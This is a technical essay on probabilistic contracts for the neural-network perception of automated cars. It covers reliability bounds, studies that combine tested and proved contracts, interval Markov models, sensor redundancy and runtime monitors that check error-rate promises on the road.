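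For two components at 99%, the sum rule guarantees at least 98%, however their failures are related. The actual reliability is 98% if the two never fail in the same run, 98.01% if they fail independently and 99% if they always fail together. Assuming independence would gain only 0.01 percentage points, so there is little reason to assume it for reliable components in a chain. (Redundant sensors are different, because the danger is that both fail together.) The gain is larger with many components or low reliabilities. For a hundred components at 99%, the sum rule gives a lower bound of 0%, while independence would give 37%.

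Both figures have to refer to the same runs. If the estimator's 99% applies to single frames and the brakes' 99% to whole approaches, an engineer has to convert the estimator's figure to a rate per approach before adding the failure rates. With 50 frames per approach and no knowledge of how the errors are related, the estimator is guaranteed to be accurate in every frame of an approach with a probability of only 1 − 50 · 0.01 = 50%.

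The distribution of runs also has to stay the same, which is easy to overlook when engineers replace a component. Vin and colleagues say that one advantage of contracts is that only the changed components need new tests. This is safe for a contract proved for every input, but not always for one based on tests. Suppose the brakes fail to deliver 8 m/s² only when they are hot, and then in 20% of approaches. If they are hot in 5% of approaches, they fail in 1% of all approaches. A new distance estimator that triggers more braking could make them hot in 15% of approaches, which would raise the failure rate to 3% even though the brakes themselves are unchanged.

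### Guarantees for every input

Hampus and Nyberg avoid this problem by requiring the stated probability to hold for every input history that satisfies the assumption. Their example is a power supply with a main source and a backup that has to charge first.

| Part | Contract |
|---|---|
| Main source | Runs for at least 6 h with a probability of at least 70% |
| Backup | If the main source runs for at least 3 h before it fails, the backup then supplies power for 2 h with a probability of at least 80% |
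| Whole system | Supplies power for the first 7 h with a probability of more than 45% |

If both parts succeed, there is power for at least 8 h. The sum rule gives this a probability of at least 70% + 80% − 100% = 50%, which is enough, but the backup's contract supports a higher bound. The backup must succeed with 80% probability no matter when the main source fails after the first 3 h, so its failures can't be concentrated in the runs in which the main source lasted 6 h. The system therefore succeeds in at least 80% of those runs, or 0.8 · 0.7 = 56% of all runs. Multiplying the probabilities here doesn't require the parts to fail independently.

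In *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, Hampus and Nyberg automate the check. Their algorithm groups runs by which assumptions and guarantees they satisfy. In the example, six of the 16 groups are impossible, such as those in which the main source lasts 6 h but not 3 h. The algorithm then looks for probabilities of the remaining groups that satisfy the parts' contracts but violate the system's contract. These conditions are linear inequalities, and if they have no solution, the parts' contracts together refine the system's contract.

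If the inequalities have a solution, the algorithm returns "unknown", because the inequalities describe the backup only by its average over all runs that satisfy its assumption. If the system requirement were 52% instead of 45%, the algorithm would find a solution at 50% and return "unknown", even though the contracts guarantee 56%.

A contract that holds for every input history is useful in a proof, but for a neural network it is as hard to support as a coverage guarantee for every frame. So in practice, a tested perception contract takes the weaker form used in ScenicProver, where the contract holds with some probability over one stated distribution of runs.

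### Combining the confidence

Three contracts with a reliability of 99% give 97% by the sum rule. If each 99% comes from a test with 99.9% confidence, the 97% is certain to be correct only when all three bounds are. ScenicProver assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent and multiplies the confidences:

0.999³ ≈ 99.7003%

Independence is doubtful here, because the tool can use the same simulated run as evidence for several contracts. An unlucky batch of runs could then make several bounds too high at once. But the assumption is also unnecessary, because each bound has at most a 0.1% probability of being wrong, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 0.3% even if the errors are dependent. The combined confidence is therefore at least 99.7%, practically the same as the figure that assumes independence.

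In tests without failures, raising confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% takes only a third more runs. Demonstrating higher reliability takes more testing, because halving the permitted failure rate doubles the number of runs, and every component that can fail uses up part of the failure rate permitted for the whole system.

Testing components separately can take more runs than testing the whole car. To claim 99% reliability with 99.8% confidence, a manufacturer that tests whole cars needs 619 runs without a failure. To support the same claim by testing the estimator and the brakes separately, it must show with 99.9% confidence that each fails in at most 0.5% of runs, which takes 1,379 runs without a failure for each component. Contracts save effort only if engineers can prove some of them, reuse earlier evidence or test a component much more cheaply than a car.

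### Contracts that hold because their assumption fails

ScenicProver counts a run as satisfying the contract if "the assumption implies the guarantee" is true in that run. This implication is also true whenever the assumption is false, so if a contract assumes fog, every run without fog counts as a success.

Suppose a contract assumes fog, fog occurs in 10% of runs, and the guarantee fails in half of those. The contract is violated in 5% of all runs, so its reliability is 95%. The component still works only half of the time in fog, so the 95% should not be read as its reliability in fog.

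An engineer can recover the figure she needs if she knows how often the assumption holds. With a reliability p for the implication and a probability a for the assumption, the guarantee holds in at least

1 − (1 − p)/a

of the runs that satisfy the assumption. For p = 95% and a = 10%, this gives 50%. If a is 5% or less, the 95% says nothing about those runs at all. A contract for a rare condition therefore needs a reliability very close to 100%, or tests restricted to that condition, as in the separate guarantees for each driving situation.

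The sum rule should still use the implication, because a component that fails in 5% of all runs adds 5 percentage points to the sum for the car, whether those failures are spread out or all occur in fog. Hampus and Nyberg's contracts avoid the misreading because their probability applies only where the assumption holds. Runs where it does not hold aren't counted as successes, even though the contracts require nothing of the component there.

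### An emergency brake in ScenicProver

Vin and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of their emergency brake, which must keep the car more than 5 m behind the one in front. A filter reports the median of the distances measured by the radar, laser and camera. A throttle controller keeps the car at its target distance, and a safety filter replaces the controller's command with full braking when the reported distance becomes too small.

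The contract for perception requires an error of at most 0.1 m. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar and the laser meet this limit under their manufacturers' conditions, which are a car in front at least 1.8 m wide and suitable weather. When both conditions hold, the filter's output is also within 0.1 m of the truth, whatever the camera reports. This is because the filter outputs the middle of the three values, which is either one of the two accurate values or a camera value that lies between them.

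They proved the contracts of the two filters in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They also proved in Lean that accurate distances, full braking and the resulting loss of speed together keep the car more than 5 m away. They assumed a brake reliability of 99% with 99.9% confidence, because a manufacturer could establish it by separate tests. They also assumed an exact speedometer.

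The two sensor conditions held in 35% of the scenes, which therefore needed no simulation, so all the computing time could go to the other 65%. Vin and colleagues combine the two cases with an operation called weak merge. The merged contract applies when either assumption holds, and ensures that at least one of the two guarantees is met. Merging doesn't weaken the guarantee here, because both contracts guarantee 0.1 m. If one contract guaranteed 1.5 m in clear air and the other 4 m in fog, the merged contract would guarantee only 4 m in either condition.

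The results after 8 hours of computing were as follows:

| | Without sensor guarantees | With sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | 3,594 | 5,519 |
| Runs simulated among these | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs that violated the distance contract | 220 | 197 |
| Reliability of perception, at 99.9% confidence | at least 92.55% | at least 95.59% |
| Reliability of the car, at 99.8% confidence | at least 91.55% | at least 94.59% |

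The last row follows from the sum rule, which subtracts one percentage point for the brakes. Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes of testing with the sensor guarantees gave a better bound than 8 hours without them.

They describe the weaker result as testing the system as a monolith, but the test covered perception as one block and used the same assumption about the brakes. A test of the whole car would count as failures only the runs in which it came within 5 m of the other car. An error of just over 0.1 m probably does no harm in most runs, so such a test might have supported a higher figure than either of these.

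The counts also cast doubt on the size of the gain. In the test with sensor guarantees, all 197 violations came from the difficult scenes and amount to 3.6% of all runs counted. If the easy scenes had also produced no violations in the test without guarantees, its violation rate should have been about 3.6% too, but it was 6.1%. Either the simulated sensors sometimes failed to meet their assumed guarantees, or the two tests differed in some other respect. With a rate of 3.6%, the test without guarantees would have supported a reliability of about 95.4% for perception, and the gain would have been about 0.2 percentage points instead of three.

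A second study, with a drone flying along a wall in wind, gives cleaner evidence because no run failed. The assumed sensor and actuator guarantees covered 53% of the scenes. Compared with a test of the whole drone, this roughly doubled the number of runs that counted, from 1,752 to 3,718. The guaranteed reliability rose from 99.61% to 99.81%, so the maximum failure rate under the guarantee roughly halved.

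Neither study included a neural network. The car's camera was simulated by a line of code that added a little random noise to the true distance, and the radar and laser readings were also true distances with added errors. This simulated camera can't fail to detect a car or misclassify it as sky. The contract for the braking car assumed that both cars drove no faster than 5.4 m/s, or about 19 km/h. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

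Writing the proofs may soon be the easiest part. The proofs for the brake took considerable time by hand, while those for the drone took a few minutes with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, but it can't check whether a real radar meets the contract that the proof assumes.

### From the requirement down to the detector

Engineers often have to work in the other direction, from the requirement on the car to the requirements on perception, as Deglurkar and colleagues do with their quotient. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) does this without probabilities, for contracts in a logic that can express what must always hold and what must happen again and again. Its example is an emergency brake that must keep a clearance from an obstacle at every time step. The contract operations derive what this requires of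 the components and the surroundings. In one contract, the predicted clearance one second ahead is the present distance minus the distance travelled in that second. The vehicle's speed may differ from the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s, so at a distance of 10 m, with 1 m of clearance to keep, the command may be at most 8.5 m/s. If the distance reading could also be 2 m too long, the limit at a reading of 10 m would be 6.5 m/s.

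With probabilities, the sum rule can be solved for the missing component. If the system needs a reliability of p and everything apart from perception achieves p₁, perception needs at least

p + 1 − p₁

Incer and colleagues apply Pacti, their tool for computing with contracts, to a car approaching a crosswalk. They start from a requirement on the car and derive the detection rates that perception has to reach. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the car has to stop at 99% of occupied crosswalks and drive through 95% of empty ones without stopping. When the detection is correct, the controller and brakes respond correctly at 99.7% of occupied crosswalks and 99% of empty ones. The detector therefore has to find the pedestrian at 99.3% of occupied crosswalks and recognise 96% of empty ones as empty.

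The two rates have to stay separate, because a single accuracy figure could be high despite a high miss rate if many of the crosswalks were empty and easy to classify. As with the detector at night, there may be no detection threshold that meets the requirements for both rates. If wet roads reduced the 99.7% figure to 98.5%, the rule would require a detection rate of 100.5%, which is impossible.

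### The weakest assumption about a network

A detection rate per crosswalk does not specify which sequences of outputs count as a detection. A contract that demands a correct output in every frame is usually stricter than necessary. Suppose the braking car starts braking at any reading of 45 m or less and continues until it stops. At 20 m/s and ten frames per second, it takes pictures at 45, 43, 41, 39, 37 and 35 m, and it can still stop if it starts braking at any of these distances. If at least one of the six readings is 45 m or less, the car is safe; otherwise it hits the obstacle. This is therefore the weakest assumption about the estimator that makes the car safe.

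If the controller may release the brakes again after a long reading, the safe sequences are much harder to list by hand. In later work, Păsăreanu and colleagues generate such assumptions automatically for an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centre line of a taxiway. They replace the network with a stand-in that may output anything, trace the possible output sequences through a finite model of the aircraft and its controller, and exclude those that can lead to an unsafe state. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption. Computing it doesn't require analysing the network, but finding out how often the network satisfies it still requires testing.

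This test can rank estimators differently from a test of every frame. The noisy camera gives at least one reading that is 15 m too long in 39% of approaches, but it violates the weakest assumption only if at least five readings in a row are wrong, which happens in at most one approach in ten billion. The loose camera gives six wrong readings in a row whenever it slips, so it still violates the assumption in one approach in 100.

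## From single frames to whole drives

In a 3 s approach to an obstacle, a camera that delivers ten frames per second produces 30 distance estimates. Suppose 1% of all estimates violate the error bound. By the sum rule (union bound), at most 30% of approaches contain a violation. If the frames are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%. If the violations fill every frame of one approach in 100 and the other 99 have none, it is 1%. As with the loose and the noisy camera, coverage per frame is the same in all these cases and doesn't determine how many approaches end safely.

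Errors that occur in consecutive frames affect the fewest approaches to an obstacle, but they are the most dangerous. Software can filter out an isolated bad frame, but not a run of them that lasts until the car hits the obstacle.

### Runs of errors

A simple filter gives the controller the median of the last five readings. If no more than two of the five are wrong, the median lies within the range of the correct ones. The filter delays the response to a new obstacle, which has to appear in three frames before the median reflects it. The third frame comes 0.2 s after the first, and at 20 m/s the car covers 4 m in that time. Three bad frames in a row can make the median wrong. A longer window would tolerate longer runs of bad frames but delay braking further.

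A tracker filters out brief misses by keeping track of an object that the detector has temporarily lost. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped one. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row. Based on the physics of the approach, the paper calculates that five more misses lead to a crash, for a total of 14 in a row.

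How often that happens depends far more on how misses follow one another than on how many there are. Suppose a detector misses the car in 1% of frames, and after a miss it misses the next frame with probability r. All 14 frames in a given stretch are then misses with probability 0.01 · r¹³:

| Probability r that a miss follows a miss | Probability of 14 misses in a given stretch of 14 frames |
|---|---|
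| 1% (independent frames) | 1 in 10²⁸ |
| 50% | 1.2 in a million |
| 90% | 0.25% |
| 99% | 0.88% |

A test that only counts frames gives all four detectors the same recall of 99%. But successive frames show nearly the same picture, so whatever made the detector miss the car in one frame is usually still there in the next. If misses were independent, even a detector that missed the car in 10% of frames would be good enough, because at 36,000 frames an hour, runs of 14 misses would begin at most 3.6 times in ten billion hours.

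Persistence also matters for phantom objects, since a phantom in a single frame hardly slows the car, while one that persists makes it brake. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure a phantom by the total speed the car loses to it, and a missed object by the peak braking it would require and the smallest swerve that would avoid it. They score single frames and then combine the scores for each tracked object. On two sets of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their chosen thresholds. They recommend the scores for finding the failures worth studying, but not as a substitute for testing the whole car in operation.

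### Interval Markov models

Engineers can also compute the probability of a crash from a model of the car's whole approach to an obstacle. A Markov model consists of states, such as "43 m away at 20 m/s", and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. These probabilities depend on perception, because the car brakes if the detector finds the obstacle and otherwise drives on. Tests can only give a confidence interval for the detection probability, so an interval Markov model stores that interval instead of a single number. A model checker, a program that examines all possible courses of the model, then finds the values within the intervals that make a crash most likely.

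Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build the intervals in three steps:

1. They divide the distances to the obstacle into bins, for example 5 m wide, and sort the labelled frames into them.
2. For each bin they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability. If all the intervals are to hold together with 95% confidence and there are 40 bins, each interval needs a confidence of 99.875%.
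3. They widen each interval, because detection may be easier at the near end of a bin than at the far end. A smooth curve fitted to all the data (a logistic regression) shows how much the probability changes within the bin, and they add that amount on both sides.

Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 frames taken between 40 and 45 m. The second step gives an interval of about 87% to 93%. If the curve rises by four percentage points within the bin, the third step widens this to between 83% and 97%. Let the interval for 35 to 40 m be 90% to 99%. The braking car has six chances to start braking between 45 and 35 m, three in each bin, and crashes only if the detector misses the obstacle every time. The model checker's worst case is

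0.17³ · 0.10³ ≈ 4.9 in a million

and its best case is 0.03³ · 0.01³, or about 2.7 in 10¹¹. Here the worst case is easy to find by hand. In a model with thousands of states, where the car may also release the brakes after a miss, it takes a program.

### Emergency braking with YOLO11

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, using YOLO11 as the detector and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The car brakes fully if both the time to collision and a second warning index fall below their thresholds, and lightly if only one does. If the detector misses the Prius in a frame, the car doesn't brake in that time step. The safety requirement is that the car stays more than 5 m from the Prius.

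For the model, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s from about 210 m, which gave 181,000 labelled frames. To measure the true crash rate, they ran 500 more approaches with the braking system switched on, starting at 50 m and 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the true rate lies between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. No manufacturer would accept such a system, but the high crash rate made it possible to test the method, since 500 runs could not have measured a rate of one in a million.

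The model's range for the probability of a safe stop contained the whole measured interval at every bin width. An earlier method, which treats the measured detection rates as exact, never did. Without the third step, the model worked only with small bins. Intervals taken directly from the fitted curve failed with small bins, although they were almost perfect in a preliminary test where the simulated detector followed exactly that kind of curve.

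The ranges are wide for several reasons. Small bins contain few frames, which widens the intervals in the second step, while large bins require more widening in the third. Each state also covers a range of possible car positions, and the model checker assumes the least favourable one each time. In the preliminary test, Cleaveland and colleagues added only 70% of the calculated widening and the range still contained the true value, so some of the widening was unnecessary there. The proof holds only with the full widening, and only if the curve captures the real change within each bin.

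But the model can also underestimate risk, because it gives each distance one range of detection probabilities regardless of whether the detector has just missed the obstacle. Suppose mud covers the lens in 5% of approaches, and the detector always misses the obstacle in those approaches and always detects it in the rest. The detection rate is then 95% at every distance, which lies inside both intervals of the braking example. The model therefore guarantees at most 4.9 crashes per million approaches, but the car crashes in 5% of them, about 10,000 times as often. The CARLA study doesn't reveal this weakness because it describes no conditions like mud on the lens that persist throughout some runs but not others.

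Adding the state of the lens to the model would solve the problem in this example. The engineers would then need to determine how often the lens is dirty by counting approaches or days rather than frames. The Clopper–Pearson intervals have a similar problem, because they are computed as if the 181,000 frames were independent, although the frames come from only 500 runs.

### When the environment changes

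A crash probability computed for one environment may be wrong in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore add a test of whether the old model still applies. From data collected in the new environment, they compute a probability distribution over the error rates that may hold there. The share of this distribution that falls inside the old intervals is the validity of the model. The result is a nested guarantee:

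with probability 1 − γ, the old model covers the new environment, and the system there succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − β

Unlike confidence, 1 − γ is a degree of belief about this particular environment. It starts from an assumed distribution and changes with the data.

Neither of their two experiments concerns driving. In the first, a simulated agent has to reach a point without hitting the barriers behind it, and its estimates of the point's position contain random errors. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. From the starting corner, the model guaranteed success in at least 69% of runs. In the validity tests, the guaranteed range was 58% to 100%.

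| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Validity of the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (four data sets) | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Estimates shifted by 2.45 to 3.00 units (ten data sets) | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0% |

The validity score separates the two groups perfectly, but the task was easy. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, for which they could not determine whether the old model applied, and an engineer would need the score most in those cases.

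The guarantee was also far weaker than the observed performance. Every run in the unchanged environment succeeded, yet the nested statement gives only a 65% to 78% belief that the success rate is at least 58%. Much of this gap comes from the coarse tiles. The model contained every course the real system took, but only about a fifth of its transitions matched real ones, so the worst case could include many moves the agent never makes. The guaranteed success rate was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide, 69.5% with 0.75-unit tiles and 99.98% with 0.5-unit tiles. The last figure doesn't match the 69% and 58% that the same paper gives for 0.5-unit tiles, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

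The second experiment used camera pictures of the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car has to gather momentum to get up a hill. The model guaranteed success in 99.91% of runs from two starting states. In both, the car started at or near top speed, only a few time steps from the goal.

Peper and colleagues take the median validity over all states as the validity of the whole model, because states with little data would otherwise pull the score down. The theorem covers only their most conservative variant. The median is also a poor choice for a car, since up to half of the states could have a lower validity, and these may include states in the last 40 m before an obstacle. Like Cleaveland and colleagues, they draw a new disturbance at every time step, so neither model covers fog that lasts for a whole drive.

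### The rates that driving requires

A camera with ten frames per second delivers 36,000 frames an hour. A bound with 99% coverage allows 360 of them to be wrong. To limit failures to one in a million hours by the union bound, at most 2.8 in 10¹¹ frames may be wrong:

| Permitted failures | Permitted share of wrong frames | Failure-free driving needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 2.8 in 10⁸ | 3,000 hours |
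| One in a million hours | 2.8 in 10¹¹ | 3 million hours |
| One in a billion hours | 2.8 in 10¹⁴ | 3 billion hours |

The values in the last column are about three times the average time between permitted failures, the same factor that 95% confidence requires in calibration. Calibrating on frames instead of hours does not reduce the hours needed, because calibrating to a miss rate of 2.8 in 10¹¹ requires about 1.1 · 10¹¹ independent frames, which again amount to 3 million hours.

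The last row is the target in the original paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and assume, based on airbags and aviation standards, that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Collecting a billion hours of data would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year, and any change to the planning software would require collecting the data again.

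Not every wrong frame causes a failure, so the union bound is stricter than necessary. If 93% of errors are harmless, as the results of Kaul and colleagues suggest, an error rate of 1% gives a harmful error rate of 0.07%. That is still 25 million times the rate per frame that would be permitted for one failure in a million hours. Filters could close the remaining gap if errors were independent, but the table of runs shows that they achieve little when misses persist from frame to frame.

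### Three sensors and a vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to reach the target by combining sensors. Three independently built subsystems, each using a different technology, decide whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. The car then makes a dangerous miss or a dangerous false alarm only if at least two subsystems make the same error.

Let p be the probability per hour that one subsystem makes a dangerous miss, and let the same limit apply to false alarms. If two subsystems fail independently, both fail with a probability of at most p². To allow for some dependence, they assume a limit of c·p² for each pair, where c is a constant. There are three pairs and two kinds of mistake, so the car makes a dangerous mistake with a probability of at most

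6·c·p²

With c = 1 and a target of one in a billion, p can be as high as 1.3 in 100,000, or one failure in about 77,000 hours. Each subsystem therefore needs on the order of 10⁵ hours of testing instead of 10⁹, and engineers can run the tests on recorded data without driving again after every software update.

The majority vote is a compromise between misses and false alarms. If the car braked whenever any one subsystem reported danger, a miss would require all three to fail, but the false alarms of all three would add up. Under the majority rule, the car does not brake for a pedestrian whom only the radar detects.

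The limit for the car depends heavily on c. If 1% of a subsystem's failures have a cause that also disables a second one, the probability that both fail is 0.01·p instead of p², so c is 0.01/p, or about 770. The limit for the car then rises to 7.7 in ten million hours, roughly 770 times the target, even though each subsystem still passes its own test. Data can hardly rule out such a shared cause, because showing with 95% confidence that a pair fails together rarely enough would take about 18 billion hours of testing, more than a direct test of the whole car.

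The evidence for a small c therefore has to come from knowledge of how the sensors fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar works well in the bad weather that affects cameras, but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, which don't affect cameras. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar. But the camera tends to miss objects in such weather, while the lidar detects phantom objects where its light reflects off particles in the air. Because they count the two kinds of mistake separately, they still expect approximate independence. They add that the affected sensors would make the car drive slowly, so a false alarm does little harm.

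This is a reasonable argument for typical failures, but the target concerns the rarest ones. Dense fog also weakens the laser light returning to the lidar, so it can miss the same pedestrian as the camera. If that happens in 1% of the camera's dangerous misses, the calculation above applies. Slow driving helps only if the car detects the fog in time. Glare from a low sun is easier to deal with because radar doesn't depend on visible light. But glare can blind several cameras at once, so a second camera is a poor substitute for a second kind of sensor.

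Separate training doesn't make networks independent either. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) found that networks for the same computer vision task made correlated errors in at least some cases. The correlation remained when they kept the training data, architecture and training separate, and when they trained the networks specifically to err independently. Their result counts most strongly against assuming independence between two networks that receive similar images. It leaves open how closely camera and radar errors are related, though networks for different sensors may also share a cause of error, for example if the people who labelled the data always left out wheelchair users.

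### From a permitted crash rate to a test

Safety standards separate faults from weaknesses of this kind. ISO 26262 covers hardware failures and software bugs, and sets failure targets for hardware. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car without any such fault can still crash because of a bad decision, and in 2017 they found no standard for that. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as built but isn't good enough for the task, such as a detector that overlooks a pedestrian. It calls for an argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, but the manufacturer chooses and justifies the numerical targets. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

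Such an argument has to connect a crash rate with test results for a network. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier work lacked this connection. For example, one template for safety arguments contains the sample claims that a car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

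Their own template, ISCaP, makes the connection through hazardous misperception patterns. A pattern combines a driving scenario with all the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. Missing vehicles within 20 m in at least 30% of frames, for example, is a property of a drive rather than of a single frame. The engineers first divide the permitted crash rate among the patterns. For each pattern, they then give limits for how often the scenario occurs, how often the errors occur in it and how often a crash follows. They split the error rate further by conditions that affect only perception, and finally trace it back to errors in single frames. Every step down to the test results is a calculation, so statistical judgement is needed only for the test results. The template assumes that all other parts of the car work as designed.

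The stopped-car scenario, to which *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies the ISCaP template, illustrates the benefit. Suppose a car meets a stopped vehicle once every ten hours, and the manufacturer permits one crash of this kind per million hours. The pattern of 14 misses is then allowed in at most one of every 100,000 approaches. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 approaches without a failure. These would again take 3 million hours in ordinary traffic, but only 250 hours if staged or simulated at 3 s each.

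That saving is real only if the staged approaches are as varied as those on the road, with muddy lenses, low sun and unusual vehicles in the same proportions. The list of patterns must also be complete, because the calculation leaves out any crash that fits none of them. The last step of the template, from patterns to frames, brings back the problem of runs. A miss rate of 1% per frame could mean almost no runs of 14 misses or as many as one in about every hundred approaches, so engineers have to count the runs directly.

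## Monitoring the contract on the road

A customer's car lacks the instruments that engineers use to measure the true distance during testing. If the estimator reports 37 m and the obstacle is 34 m away, the 3 m error breaks the 2 m bound, but the car has only the 37 m estimate. Nobody can therefore monitor a perception contract directly during a drive, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* points out. A runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether parts of a contract hold, has to use other evidence.

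### What a car can check without the true distance

A contract's assumption is often easier to check than its guarantee. A rain sensor, a light meter and a GPS receiver can check much of what the contract assumes about weather, light and location. Suppose, as before, that 2% of frames are foggy and that the 2 m bound fails in 25% of foggy frames and 0.5% of clear ones. A fog detector that recognises 95% of foggy frames cuts the failures that occur in fog without warning from 0.5% of all frames to 0.025%. It doesn't reduce the failures in clear frames, which make up 0.49% of all frames. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of clear frames, about a third of its alarms are false.

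The car can also compare its current error bound with the widest bound its planner can handle. This check uses only values the car already has. It works when the network outputs a large uncertainty for a difficult image, but fails when the network is wrong and outputs a small uncertainty.

A monitor can prove a violation without the true distance by comparing readings. At 20 m/s and ten frames per second, the distance to a stationary obstacle falls by 2 m per frame. If two consecutive readings are each within 2 m of the true distance, the reported distance can fall by at most 6 m or rise by at most 2 m between them. Any larger change means that at least one reading broke the bound. Similarly, if two sensors each have a 2 m bound and their simultaneous readings differ by more than 4 m, at least one sensor has broken its bound, though the difference doesn't show which.

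When the contracts are probabilistic, comparing two sensors tests their coverage without labels. If each sensor has 99% coverage, they differ by more than 4 m in at most 2% of frames, by the sum rule. A long-run rate of 5% would therefore refute at least one of the contracts. A low rate doesn't confirm them, because the sensors may be wrong together. The loosely mounted camera that reads 15 m too long throughout an approach gives perfectly consistent frames. A radar would expose the error, but a second camera on the same bracket might not.

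A car can label some of its own frames later, once it is closer to the object. Suppose the estimator puts a parked van 63 m away, and after the car has driven 50 m, a short-range sensor measures the remaining distance as 10 m. The van was 60 m away, so the estimate was 3 m too long. The car can also label earlier frames in which it missed the van, but this method leaves out objects it never detected and most moving ones. Manufacturers can also run a network in shadow mode, where it processes real drives without influencing the car. Herd and colleagues call the resulting outputs "safe probes" and use them to update the guarantee for each driving situation. Late labels can show that coverage has fallen, but they arrive too late to help the car respond to the obstacle that produced them.

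### How many violations refute a promise of 99%

One confirmed error of 3 m refutes a contract that limits the error to 2 m. But a contract with 99% coverage allows one violation in 100 frames, or one every ten seconds at ten frames per second, so a single violation doesn't refute it. The monitor has to test whether violations are too frequent, and do so as the data arrive. It can't repeat a fixed test every minute, because even a good estimator would eventually fail one by chance.

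The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. The engineer picks a violation rate that would worry her, say 3% where the contract promised 1%. The monitor starts with the number 1 and multiplies it after every labelled frame:

violation: 0.03/0.01 = 3

no violation: 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98

The product is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed sequence is at a rate of 3% than at 1%. The monitor raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 1,000.

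If the true rate is 1%, the average factor is 0.01 · 3 + 0.99 · (0.97/0.99) = 1. The ratio then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one euro in a fair game and can't go into debt. The chance that he ever reaches 1,000 euros is at most one in 1,000, since otherwise he could win on average by stopping there. The monitor can therefore check the ratio after every frame for the whole life of the car, and the probability of a false alarm stays at most 0.1%.

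If the true rate is 3%, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.03 · ln 3 + 0.97 · ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per frame. It has to reach ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91, which takes about 525 frames, with about 16 violations among them. The time depends heavily on how far the true rate lies above the promised one:

| True violation rate | Average frames to an alarm, test set for 3% | Average frames to an alarm, test set for 2% |
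|---|---|---|
| 3% | 525 | 630 |
| 2% | 3,500 | 1,770 |
| 1.5% | usually no alarm | 17,000 |

An estimator that commits 50% more violations than its contract allows can therefore stay in service for a long time, and a test tuned to a 3% violation rate will probably never detect it.

A long record of good frames also slows the test. After an hour at the promised rate, the logarithm of the ratio has fallen to about −332. If the camera then comes loose and the rate jumps to 3%, the monitor needs 42 minutes of labelled frames to get back to where it started. Engineers who want to detect such changes reset the ratio to 1 whenever it drops below 1. This removes the lifetime limit on false alarms, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise one. With a threshold of 1,000, it raises one every few hours of driving. Raising the threshold until false alarms occur once in 1,000 hours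 roughly doubles the time to detection.

These figures hold only for independent frames. Seven violations in a row multiply the ratio by 3⁷ = 2,187, so a single bad stretch of 0.7 s sets off the alarm, even if such stretches are rare enough for the contract to allow them. The engineer can use only frames that are far enough apart to be independent. If a gap of ten seconds is enough, collecting 525 frames takes almost an hour and a half instead of 52 seconds. If the cause of the errors lasts for an entire drive, like mud on the lens, she can count only one frame per drive and needs 525 drives. A manufacturer can collect that many from its fleet in a day, but this method can't detect a muddy lens on a single car.

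### Widening the bound after each miss

Instead of raising an alarm, the car can correct the bound. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a simple rule for this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The car computes its bound from the calibration errors as usual, but with a miss rate α that changes after every frame:

new α = old α + γ · (0.01 − m)

Here 0.01 is the promised miss rate, and m is 1 if the bound has just missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.00495, which widens the next bound, and a covered frame raises α by 0.00005. It therefore takes 99 covered frames to offset one miss, which matches the promised rate of one miss in 100 frames.

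The proof adds up these steps. After T frames, α has changed by γ times the difference between 0.01·T and the number of misses. It can't fall below about −0.005, because the bound is infinite when α is zero or less, and an infinite bound never misses. If α starts at 0.01, it follows that

number of misses in T frames ≤ 0.01·T + 3

This holds for any data in any order, even if the data aren't exchangeable and we don't know how conditions have changed. No method of reweighting the calibration data can offer this.

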